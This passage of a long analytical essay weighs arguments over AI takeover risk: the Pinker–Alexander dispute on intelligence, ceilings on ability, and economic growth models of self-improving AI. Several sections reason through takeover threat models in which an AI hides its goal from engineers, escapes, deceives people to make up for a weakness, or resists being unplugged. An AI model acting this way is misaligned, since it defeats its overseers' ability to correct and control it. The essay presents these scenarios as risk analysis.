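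The reader who stressed the burden of proof also suspected AI safety researchers of bias, because being right would make them some of the most important people in history and because stories of damnation and salvation give life meaning. A superforecaster, by contrast, loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. Money could also be a source of bias, since some people's salaries depend on others taking the risk seriously, and a grantmaker already worried about AI paid for the debate and helped choose one side of it. But the institute paid both groups by the hour, whatever they predicted, and six of the proponents lowered their forecasts during the project while none raised theirs. None of these studies compared forecasts with participants' incomes or careers.

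## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

Skeptics and proponents differ by four centuries on when AI will displace humans, perhaps partly because they have different ideas of what it means for one mind to be smarter than another. If intelligence is a single quantity, a line through mice, chimpanzees and people seems to continue upward to superintelligence, but there is no such line if intelligence is a collection of separate skills. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander argued about this between September and November 2026.

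### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

On September 20, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate because some of Pinker's social media posts about AI had annoyed him. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker called such debates "a spectator sport" and repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI that makes paperclips uses human bodies as raw material. In an earlier disagreement, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* (2022), Pinker paid more attention to the blunders of GPT-3, an early language model, and Alexander to its abilities.

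In his letter, Pinker also objected to the idea of superintelligence. He thinks doom scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power, which people extrapolate from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, and that solves some problems well and others badly. "More intelligent than a human" therefore has no clear meaning until someone names the problem.

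Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he needs almost no theory of intelligence. He argues that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He complains that Pinker doubted further progress at several earlier stages. For evidence that intelligence is one thing, he points to how abilities correlate in people, other animals and AI models. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason to expect this at any particular point, including just below human level.

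Alexander has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker (2026) answered in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, in which he works out what that estimate requires. An AI must become superhuman, acquire the goal of killing everyone, hide it from its engineers and escape, obtain the physical means, overcome resistance at every stage, and carry out the plan without a serious mistake. For all six steps to have a combined chance of 30%, each needs a chance of about 82%. The calculation faces the usual objection to multiplying many stages. It also concerns extinction, which is harder to bring about than takeover, and only the first step depends directly on how far intelligence can rise.

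Pinker did not concede on intelligence itself. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review in Rand's voice, reports that he calls it a mechanism and not an elixir. Robbins asks Alexander, "Smarter at what?" and awards Pinker the point.

### Three claims that people run together

Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker by asking what "superintelligence" means and whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. These questions are separate from each other and from a third, which is where ability levels off. A skeptic can accept any one of the claims below and reject the others.

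| Claim | Would it block a capability jump? | Would it block a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence has no single scale** | No. AI could pass people one skill at a time | No, if AI is superior at the skills that matter |
| **Ability levels off near the human level** | Yes, for the abilities to which it applies | Not by itself. Many fast copies could still be dangerous |
| **Greater ability brings no desire for power** | No | Only if nothing else gives AI a reason to seize control |

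Pinker has long held that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and in 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* thought he had missed the argument, which relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system an incentive to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A machine whose only goal is to deliver parcels can't deliver any once someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to resist even if it has no desire for power.

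The same readers mention the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Taken literally, this agrees with Pinker that intelligence alone does not make a system ambitious, though it does not make a system kind either. The disagreement is about which goals training produces and how far an AI will go to achieve them. titotal has pointed out that billions of general intelligences already exist, namely people, and that most of them would not tear up the Earth for one fixed goal if given the power. That is fair evidence that an intelligent system need not be a fanatic. It is less reassuring about power in general, because people who gained a great deal of it have often abused it. An AI with no ambition could still become superhuman within months, so this objection applies to the seizure of power rather than to the capability jump.

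### What a correlation between abilities shows

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this pattern with a general factor, *g*, a single number per person that predicts a good part of their scores on all the tests. Alexander reminds Pinker that Pinker has defended *g* in humans. He cites studies that found a similar factor in rats and primates, and related work on birds. He suggests that differences in intelligence between species may be explained by something as simple as the number of neurons. He writes that the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without specific training in the extra skills.

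A general factor can appear without any general ability behind it. Suppose a mind has 100 separate mechanisms, the quality of each varies independently from person to person, and every test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will then share about 25 mechanisms, and their scores will correlate at about

25 / 50 = 0.5

A statistician would find a strong general factor in these scores, even though the model contains only separate mechanisms. Pinker can therefore accept every correlation Alexander cites and still keep his view of what intelligence is.

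The correlations also describe only minds that already exist. They show which abilities vary together among those minds, but can't show whether the pattern continues beyond them, or how far. They also don't provide a unit for measuring intelligence. Even if a chimpanzee is smarter than a mouse, and a person smarter than a chimpanzee, there may be no answer to how many times smarter.

AI models also differ across generations because, between GPT-2 and GPT-6, developers added computing power and data and improved their training methods. Any two skills that benefit from these changes will improve together over that period, whether or not they have anything else in common. A more informative test would be to check whether, among models of the same age and size, those that are better at translation are also better at forecasting.

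This weakens the correlation as evidence about the nature of intelligence, but hardly affects its use in the argument about a jump. If the same inputs improve most skills at once, developers can raise AI's abilities broadly without knowing whether a single faculty produces them. Untrained skills matter most here. titotal expected AI to have its worst flaws in tasks it wasn't trained for, such as conquest. That expectation is less secure if abilities often spread to new tasks.

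The improvement is not perfectly uniform, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judges that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence of a leading model but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness". Two weeks earlier, in *AI #195* (2026), he had reported that Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Two models can thus have the same score even though users find one much more helpful. This is one reviewer's opinion of one release, and the step back is tiny compared with the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Alexander's claim holds well over several generations, but less well from one release to the next.

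Others object to measuring intelligence at all. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test", and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected some 70 definitions from experts and found no two in full agreement. Brock argues that, whatever intelligence is, nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in quantities. The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, also denies that there is such a scale. If they are right, nobody should read a date off a curve labeled "intelligence" or describe a future machine as a thousand times smarter than Einstein. Forecasters would have to predict each skill separately.

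### Whether takeover needs a single scale

One system can be more capable than another even if no common scale exists. If A does at least as well as B on every task, and better on some, then A is more capable, however one weighs the tasks. A scale is necessary only when each system is better at something, because the comparison then depends on how much weight to give, say, chess and cooking. Superintelligence is close to the simple case, because it means superiority at virtually every cognitive task. That standard is demanding, but it doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity.

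An AI may need to be very good at only a limited set of things to seize control, perhaps hacking, persuasion, strategy and running large operations. It would not also need to be able to write a good novel. A capability jump could start from an even narrower set of skills, because recursive self-improvement needs AI that is excellent at AI research. The answer to Robbins's question is therefore a list of skills. To meet Pinker's objection, proponents must provide that list and argue for each skill on it, which they often fail to do when they speak of intelligence in general.

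The list also shows how uneven ability might protect people. A plan that needs several skills can fail because of the weakest one. Imagine an AI whose takeover plan has five stages, with a 95% chance of success at four of them and a 10% chance at the fifth, say because it is bad at handling surprises in the physical world. The whole plan then succeeds about 8% of the time, since

0.95⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 0.08

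Weaknesses like this are plausible. titotal gives the example of the chess champion Bobby Fischer, whose belief in wild conspiracy theories had no effect on his chess.

The protection lasts only as long as the weakness does, and an AI might get around the weakness by hiring or deceiving people who have the missing skill. If that raised the chance of success at the fifth stage to 60%, the plan would succeed about 49% of the time. Uneven ability can also make AI more dangerous. A system might become superb at finding software flaws while it still makes silly mistakes in conversation, and people who judge it by those mistakes will take too few precautions. But a system that attacks well and hides its intentions badly is likely to produce warning shots. Unevenness can therefore give people more time to respond, but they may not use it, and unevenness offers little protection against a jump that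 begins in AI research.

### A confederation of specialists

titotal took the idea of separate skills further in 2023 and argued that the most capable AI might not be a single mind at all. Olympic triathletes are rarely champions at swimming, cycling or running alone, because they have to divide their training and because each sport favors a different body. In a relay race, a team made up of the best swimmer, the best cyclist and the best runner would easily beat the best triathlete. ChatGPT could play chess at the time, but very badly compared with a specialized program such as Stockfish. titotal accepted that AI might eventually beat people at every task, but thought different systems would do it.

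The best AI would then be a group of specialists under a manager. The manager would not need to be especially smart, just as the head of a laboratory need not be smarter than its scientists. titotal found this reassuring for two reasons. If every specialist is already close to the best possible design, there is little room for a sudden explosion of ability. And people can replace a rebellious manager with an obedient one and lose almost nothing.

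General models have since done better than this argument suggests. Google DeepMind used systems specialized in mathematics to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and a year later general-purpose language models reached gold. In 2026, as Williams recounts, an Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, one of a family of models that people also use to write emails and code. Training a language model in one area seems to help it in others, whereas the triathlon comparison assumes that training for one event takes something away from the others.

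Specialized systems still have a place. Stockfish plays far better chess than any chatbot, and users also divide their work among general models. Mowshowitz mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5 despite Astra's intelligence, and recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for the hardest tasks. A general model can also run a chess engine or another specialized program when it needs one. That arrangement resembles titotal's confederation, except that the manager is now the general model, which has the widest abilities, so people would lose much more by removing it.

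They could still swap one company's model for another's while several are about equally good. This safeguard works only if people notice that the manager has turned against them and still control the computers it runs on. The replacement must also be free of the same fault, which is uncertain if rival companies train their models in similar ways.

Even if titotal is right about the design, a confederation of specialists could be more capable than any single general model, just as a relay team beats a triathlete. A takeover would not require a single AI system. One of the specialists would presumably work on AI research. Whether its work set off a jump in capability would depend on how much the others could still improve, and titotal's assumption that they would all be near their best is a claim about the limits of what such systems can do.

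### Where ability might level off

Alexander's short argument that AI must eventually pass humans because each generation is smarter is incomplete, since a quantity can rise forever without reaching a given level. If the first model had half of human ability and each later one closed half of the remaining distance, the models would reach 50%, 75%, 87.5% and so on, but never 100%. The argument also needs the premise that the ceiling on AI ability lies above the human level. For a capability jump beyond humans, the ceiling must be well above the level of the best humans.

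Alexander supports the premise by saying that nobody has a good reason to put the ceiling at any particular level. This doesn't show that the ceiling is very high, but it does count against a ceiling at human ability, because human limits have causes that machines don't share. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, while a data center can be as large as its owners can afford.

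The best reason to expect a ceiling near the human level is that language models learn from text that people wrote, and a system that only imitates people might end up about as good as they are. In some fields this has clearly not happened. Go programs, for example, passed the best professionals years ago. A computer can check who won a game of Go. It can also check whether each step of a mathematical proof follows, even for a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, which people have tried to prove since 1859. When a computer can check the results, developers can train a system on its own successes as well as on human examples.

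AI could stay near the human level for longer in politics than in mathematics, because it is much harder to check whether a political strategy was the best one available, and the result may take years to appear. Some tasks also have a fixed limit. A careful child can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. Pinker's view of intelligence as separate mechanisms fits this well because it suggests that different abilities have different limits, but it gives no reason for all of those limits to be close to human ability.

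A skeptic could instead argue that ability will keep rising but matter less and less. Hanania, in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, introduces an email discussion with Pinker that grew out of his own article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Such returns can diminish and still leave the weaker side losing almost every time. In the Elo system, which rates chess players, the share of points that a player can expect against an opponent rated *d* points lower is

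1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In chess, a rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives about 99%. The second 400 points add far less than the first because the weaker player already scores so poorly. How much of this applies to a struggle for power depends on what else decides the outcome, such as weapons, money and luck. Chess players start with equal pieces, but a government can win because it starts with more resources than its opponent.

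A ceiling at the human level would not entirely remove the danger either. Developers can copy a trained model and run each copy faster than a human thinks, so AI that never exceeded a good human researcher could still do the work of millions of researchers. The copies would not be qualitatively superintelligent, but Grace's point about the total amount of AI thinking would still apply.

To rule out a jump, a skeptic needs to show a ceiling on the particular abilities that drive AI progress. AI research is unlikely to have a low ceiling, because a computer can score much of the work, for example by testing whether a new training method gives a better model for the same cost. Other parts, such as choosing which problem to study, are harder to score and may improve more slowly. Even with a high ceiling, progress could be slow, because each improvement could take more research than the one before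 or have to wait for experiments and chips that intelligence alone can't supply.

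## Growth models of AI that improves AI

As AI advances, each improvement may take more research than the last, but AI that does research also increases the amount of research being done. Progress speeds up if the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of making improvements, and slows down otherwise. Economists have a standard model for this comparison, and in recent years several groups have tried to test this long-standing idea by fitting the model to data on AI research.

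### From Good to the 2008 debate

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". His argument is a reason to expect a better successor, but it doesn't specify how large each improvement would be or how much time would pass between improvements. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel remark in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* that Good's notion was more about how the explosion begins.

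Later authors gave timescales for an AI takeoff. Luuk (2026) quotes two of them in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. In 2008 Yudkowsky worked with the premise that self-improvement, once past a critical point, reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days.

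In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project could find a few deep insights, improve its own system and leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements that different groups would make, sell and copy, as they have throughout economic history. He also thought change could be fast, and that machine minds might one day double the world economy within weeks. They disagreed mainly about how concentrated the growth would be, and so about whether the leading AI would have close rivals. The growth models that followed treat a company or a whole research field as a single unit, so they describe how fast progress would be but not how concentrated.

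### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues against the claim that self-improving AI will get better at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, and all five of his objections are about growth.

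In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad first argues that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often fades. A well-known 1960 model, for example, extended the trend in world population to an infinite number of people by 2026. This objection is strong against Bostrom's numbers, but a takeover might need much less growth. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge.

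Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort rose 18-fold. He adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, since the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them.

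The drop in research productivity that Thorstad cites is real, and he is probably right that ideas will get harder to find, but an explosion can still happen if the drop is not steep enough to prevent it. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of capacity. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, in proportion to their capacity, the supply of research would have grown much faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The effort figure includes spending on equipment as well as people, so the return on labor alone would be lower.

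Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in a computation become instantaneous and the rest stay as slow as before, the computation runs only ten times faster. A skeptic can use this to rule out a millionfold acceleration, but a tenfold one would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The slow steps may also change, as AI learns to do things that once needed people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work in which Tom Davidson and others found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate.

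His fourth reason is physical limits. Chips need energy and expensive factories, and their transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits apply mostly to hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or builds more chips. Only the software loop can run on existing chips. It has limits too, but they depend on how good algorithms can get, which nobody knows.

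Finally, Thorstad argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. However, much of this depends on the choice of scale. On the Elo scale for chess, a linear rise means an exponential rise in the odds of winning. For self-improvement, the useful scale is the amount of research a system can do, which Thorstad's examples don't measure.

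Thorstad is more persuasive against the older arguments for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers relied on the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one observation from the dawn of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available, can't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom assumed that Moore's law had held at a roughly constant research effort, which would mean that progress gets easier as systems improve, but effort had risen 18-fold. The case for an explosion was therefore weak in 2014. Thorstad notes that without an explosion, rival projects have more time to compete for power and people have more time to react, which makes it harder for proponents to show that an AI could get the upper hand.

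### The returns to research

The model that most researchers use comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software as well. In words and symbols,

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of software, R is research effort, and c is a constant. One measure of A is how much work a fixed stock of chips can do with the best algorithms. The exponent λ measures how much faster progress gets when more research happens at once, and it is below 1 if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

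As long as people do the research, R does not depend on A. Now suppose AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

where k is another constant. If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If λ is smaller, every improvement makes the next one come later. The ratio r = λ/β is called the returns to research effort, and the threshold for acceleration is r = 1.

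Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose that β is 1 and that the first doubling of A takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before it:

| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.2** | 6 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| **1** | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| **0.7** | 6 months | 39 months | 182 months |

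Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. With r = 1.2 that takes three years, and with r = 0.7 it takes fifteen. If r stayed at 1.2, the doublings would get so short that A would become infinite after about 46 months. That can't happen, so r has to fall below 1 before then.

The pace of progress depends on more than r. The table assumes that progress starts at its old pace, but full automation might suddenly increase research effort. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run by dividing the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model generates on a task worth a day of human work. They get about 20 million, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

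If automation multiplies research effort by 100, a much smaller increase, and λ is 0.7, progress immediately becomes about 25 times faster (100^0.7 ≈ 25), and the 182 months in the bottom row shrink to about seven. Most people would call this a capability jump, though it is not an explosion in the technical sense because each doubling still takes longer than the last. A skeptic therefore can't rely on r < 1 alone and must also argue that a hundredfold increase in AI labor would speed up progress much less than this. The usual argument is that there would be too little computing power.

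### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast some technology improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. The results depend heavily on the field and on what they count as effort:

| What improved | Measure of research effort | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| **Productivity of the US economy** | Number of researchers | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| **Efficiency of the chess program Stockfish** | Tests run per day | 0.83 |
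| **Efficiency in three fields of AI** | Published papers | 1.2 to 1.9 |

The first two rows are from Erdil and colleagues, who put little trust in the first. US productivity and the number of researchers rose almost in step, so 66 years of data carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent years would. The data alone could not even establish that more researchers lead to more growth. The Stockfish estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 0.15. But testing a chess program takes computing time, so the "effort" measured here is partly computing power, which would not grow in a software intelligence explosion.

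The AI estimates come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), a study for the research group Epoch AI. Language models had the highest central estimate of r, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The interval was 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so r could easily be below 1 in those two fields.

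Chan and colleagues use these results to estimate how fast AI would improve. They average them across the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume that better software now doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months AI progress would be ten times as fast as today. The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that r stays constant, and that neither data nor computing power runs short.

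Several known errors bias estimates of r, some upward and some downward. Counting only papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which modern language models use and which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that research effort grew more slowly outside the AI companies than inside them. If so, a wider count would show less growth in effort for the same progress, and r would be higher. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, which is another reason to think they are too low.

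The largest known bias goes the other way. Computing power grew enormously over the period the data cover, and some algorithms are valuable only when there is a lot of it. The Transformer, for example, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Some of the progress attributed to researchers in the model may therefore have come from chips. If so, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen under that condition.

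### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to the compute objection, extra AI labor therefore soon becomes useless if the number of chips stays the same.

Economists represent this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on computing power K and labor L, research output is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

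The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. Let K and L both start at 1, so that F is also 1. Then keep K fixed and let the amount of AI labor grow without limit. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, the term L^ρ shrinks to nothing, and F can never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)):

| Elasticity σ | Highest possible research output, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| **0.5** | 2 times |
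| **0.83** | 32 times |
| **0.9** | 512 times |
| **1 or more** | No limit |

The objection is therefore very strong at σ = 0.5 and fairly weak at 0.9. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson examines ρ = −0.2, which is σ ≈ 0.83. Software progress would then speed up only about 30 times, however many AI researchers there were and however capable they were. He quotes Epoch AI's argument that how long any acceleration lasts depends on the elasticity σ, and that Epoch knew of no good estimate of it.

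Software can still improve rapidly for a while when research output has a ceiling. Suppose AI labor immediately raises output to a ceiling of 32 times its old level, with λ and β both equal to 1 and an original doubling time of six months. The first doubling of the software takes less than six days. Each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because ideas keep getting harder to find and output can't rise to compensate. The fifth takes three months and the tenth takes eight years. The software becomes 32 times better in about half a year, but a thousandfold improvement takes 16 years. Whether the initial burst would be enough to reach superintelligence depends on how much a 32-fold gain in efficiency would increase ability, which the model doesn't cover.

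Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over that time. If companies respond by shifting their spending toward computing power, the two inputs are good substitutes. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1.

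Whitfill and Wu got the opposite result when they used the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford as the input. Researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the best ones, and each such experiment gets more expensive as models grow. In this version, σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra AI researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

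Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the second version, which depends on that number, has almost no real data on it. Their head counts also include staff who do no research. The first version has better data, but its result is sensitive to how the price of computing power is calculated. With a different method, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly below the threshold but too close to distinguish from it.

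The key question in this disagreement is how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Some laws that predict the performance of large models from small ones have worked well for years. But an improvement seen at small scale can disappear at large scale, and only an expensive test will reveal that. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant level of skill at extrapolation would not get round the bottleneck. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at it.

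An elasticity of exactly 1 would remove the ceiling but still not be enough for an explosion. Extra labor would then always help, but only in proportion to its share of the research budget. Ho and Whitfill put the share of computing power at roughly two-thirds, which leaves a third for labor. Every estimate of r then falls to a third of its value, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, far below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r for language models without counting papers, using the growth of OpenAI's staff, its spending on computing power and the efficiency of training. Their figures imply r ≈ 0.96 before the correction and about 0.3 after it.

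The same equation, with the same data on past progress, gives either a tenfold acceleration in a year and a half or no lasting acceleration, depending on how one treats chips. The studies are also not fully independent, because they share authors. Ho and Whitfill each worked on two of them, and Davidson is a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues.

### What the models leave out

The basic model treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. But a new system may do the same work with less computing power, or it may do work that its predecessor could not do at all. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little impact on the world. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the two kinds of progress. In its model, better technology lets each chip supply more AI research and also shrinks the share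 of tasks that only humans can do. The second effect matters a great deal if research needs every kind of task, because the tasks left to people then limit the pace of the whole. By design, the model excludes shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so its conditions for an explosion concern the replacement of human labor and don't address the compute objection.

Research taste, the ability to pick experiments worth running, is also missing from the simple equation. It could be the best way to cope with a shortage of chips, since a researcher who chooses well needs fewer tests. Luuk's simulations suggest a limit to this benefit. In them, intelligence improves the choice of hypothesis but does not make the test any faster. A researcher who always makes the best choice then outperforms one who makes it a tenth of the time, and otherwise guesses, by at most a factor of ten.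 The limit follows from the assumption that every test takes the same resources. A better researcher might also design tests that need fewer resources, or learn more from each result, and either could make the advantage larger.

Models differ in how many bottlenecks they include. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) adds human labor, data, and separate needs for chips to run experiments, run AI researchers and train new models. A shortage of any of these can weaken the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. That may matter little in mathematics, programming and much of AI research, where systems can learn from their own checked results, but progress in biology might have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. An explosion could therefore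 produce AI that excels at AI research well before it produces AI that excels in every field.

Training takes time as well. The largest runs can last three months or more, so a company that trained each generation from scratch could complete only about four a year, however many AI researchers it had. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have always made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting shorter. This is true, but if training becomes ten times as efficient, a company has to choose between building the same model in nine days and building a much better one in three months. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it, and nobody knows how much improvement that allows. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, adds that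 a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that the cost of checking each new system may rise.

The equation also has no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress immediately. Real researchers have to wait for one result before they can plan the next experiment. Economists have tested the model on inputs that grow by a few percent a year. In an explosion, inputs would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years, and we have little reason to trust the equation so far outside the tested range. This counts especially against the fastest forecasts, including the seven-month example above.

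The model also has no limit on how good software can get, although r must eventually fall as software approaches such a limit. Davidson and Tom Houlden included one in their own model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), along with the initial boost from automation and the returns to research. They thought it about 60% likely that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. These percentages rest largely on their judgment about the inputs. Their forecast is still much more moderate than Yudkowsky's weeks or Bostrom's days, even though they take the possibility of an explosion very seriously. A skeptic who rejects only the old, extreme version of the explosion would still have to consider whether three years of progress in one is enough for a takeover.

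## Whether AI progress has borne out the skeptics

Growth models depend heavily on judgment, so it matters who has judged AI well so far. Both sides also cite measurements of how fast AI is improving, and these measurements became much more detailed in autumn 2026.

### Past forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the 169 participants and found that specialists and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and that both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not simply expect all technology to move slowly.

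Williams recounts that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did in July of that year. If you had trusted two forecasters equally, one who said 2.3% and one who said 50%, Bayes' rule would now make the second about 22 times as credible as the first (0.50 / 0.023 ≈ 22). One question about a mathematics contest shouldn't count for quite that much, but the forecasting groups' errors on AI were mostly in the same direction.

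The specialists were much more worried about AI than the superforecasters, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either group's view of the risk. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics have a reason to expect a capability jump sooner than they did before, but their mistake is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would try to seize power, or succeed.

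Individuals are harder to score because they seldom gave probabilities. Alexander has collected Steven Pinker's remarks on AI progress since 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted that early GPT models failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 answered correctly. In 2023 Pinker observed that chatbots could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". An internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

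Alexander chose these remarks to embarrass an opponent, and "exponentially" has no definite meaning without a specified scale. Still, Pinker repeatedly treated the mistakes of then-current models as signs of lasting limits, and later models stopped making them. His arguments about what goals AI would have don't depend on those predictions.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 scenario, published a story about how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams judges that it has held up surprisingly well. Nobody can score a story the way the institute scored the tournament, and people remember this one partly because it held up. Still, it has been more accurate than the forecasts of people who expected progress to stall.

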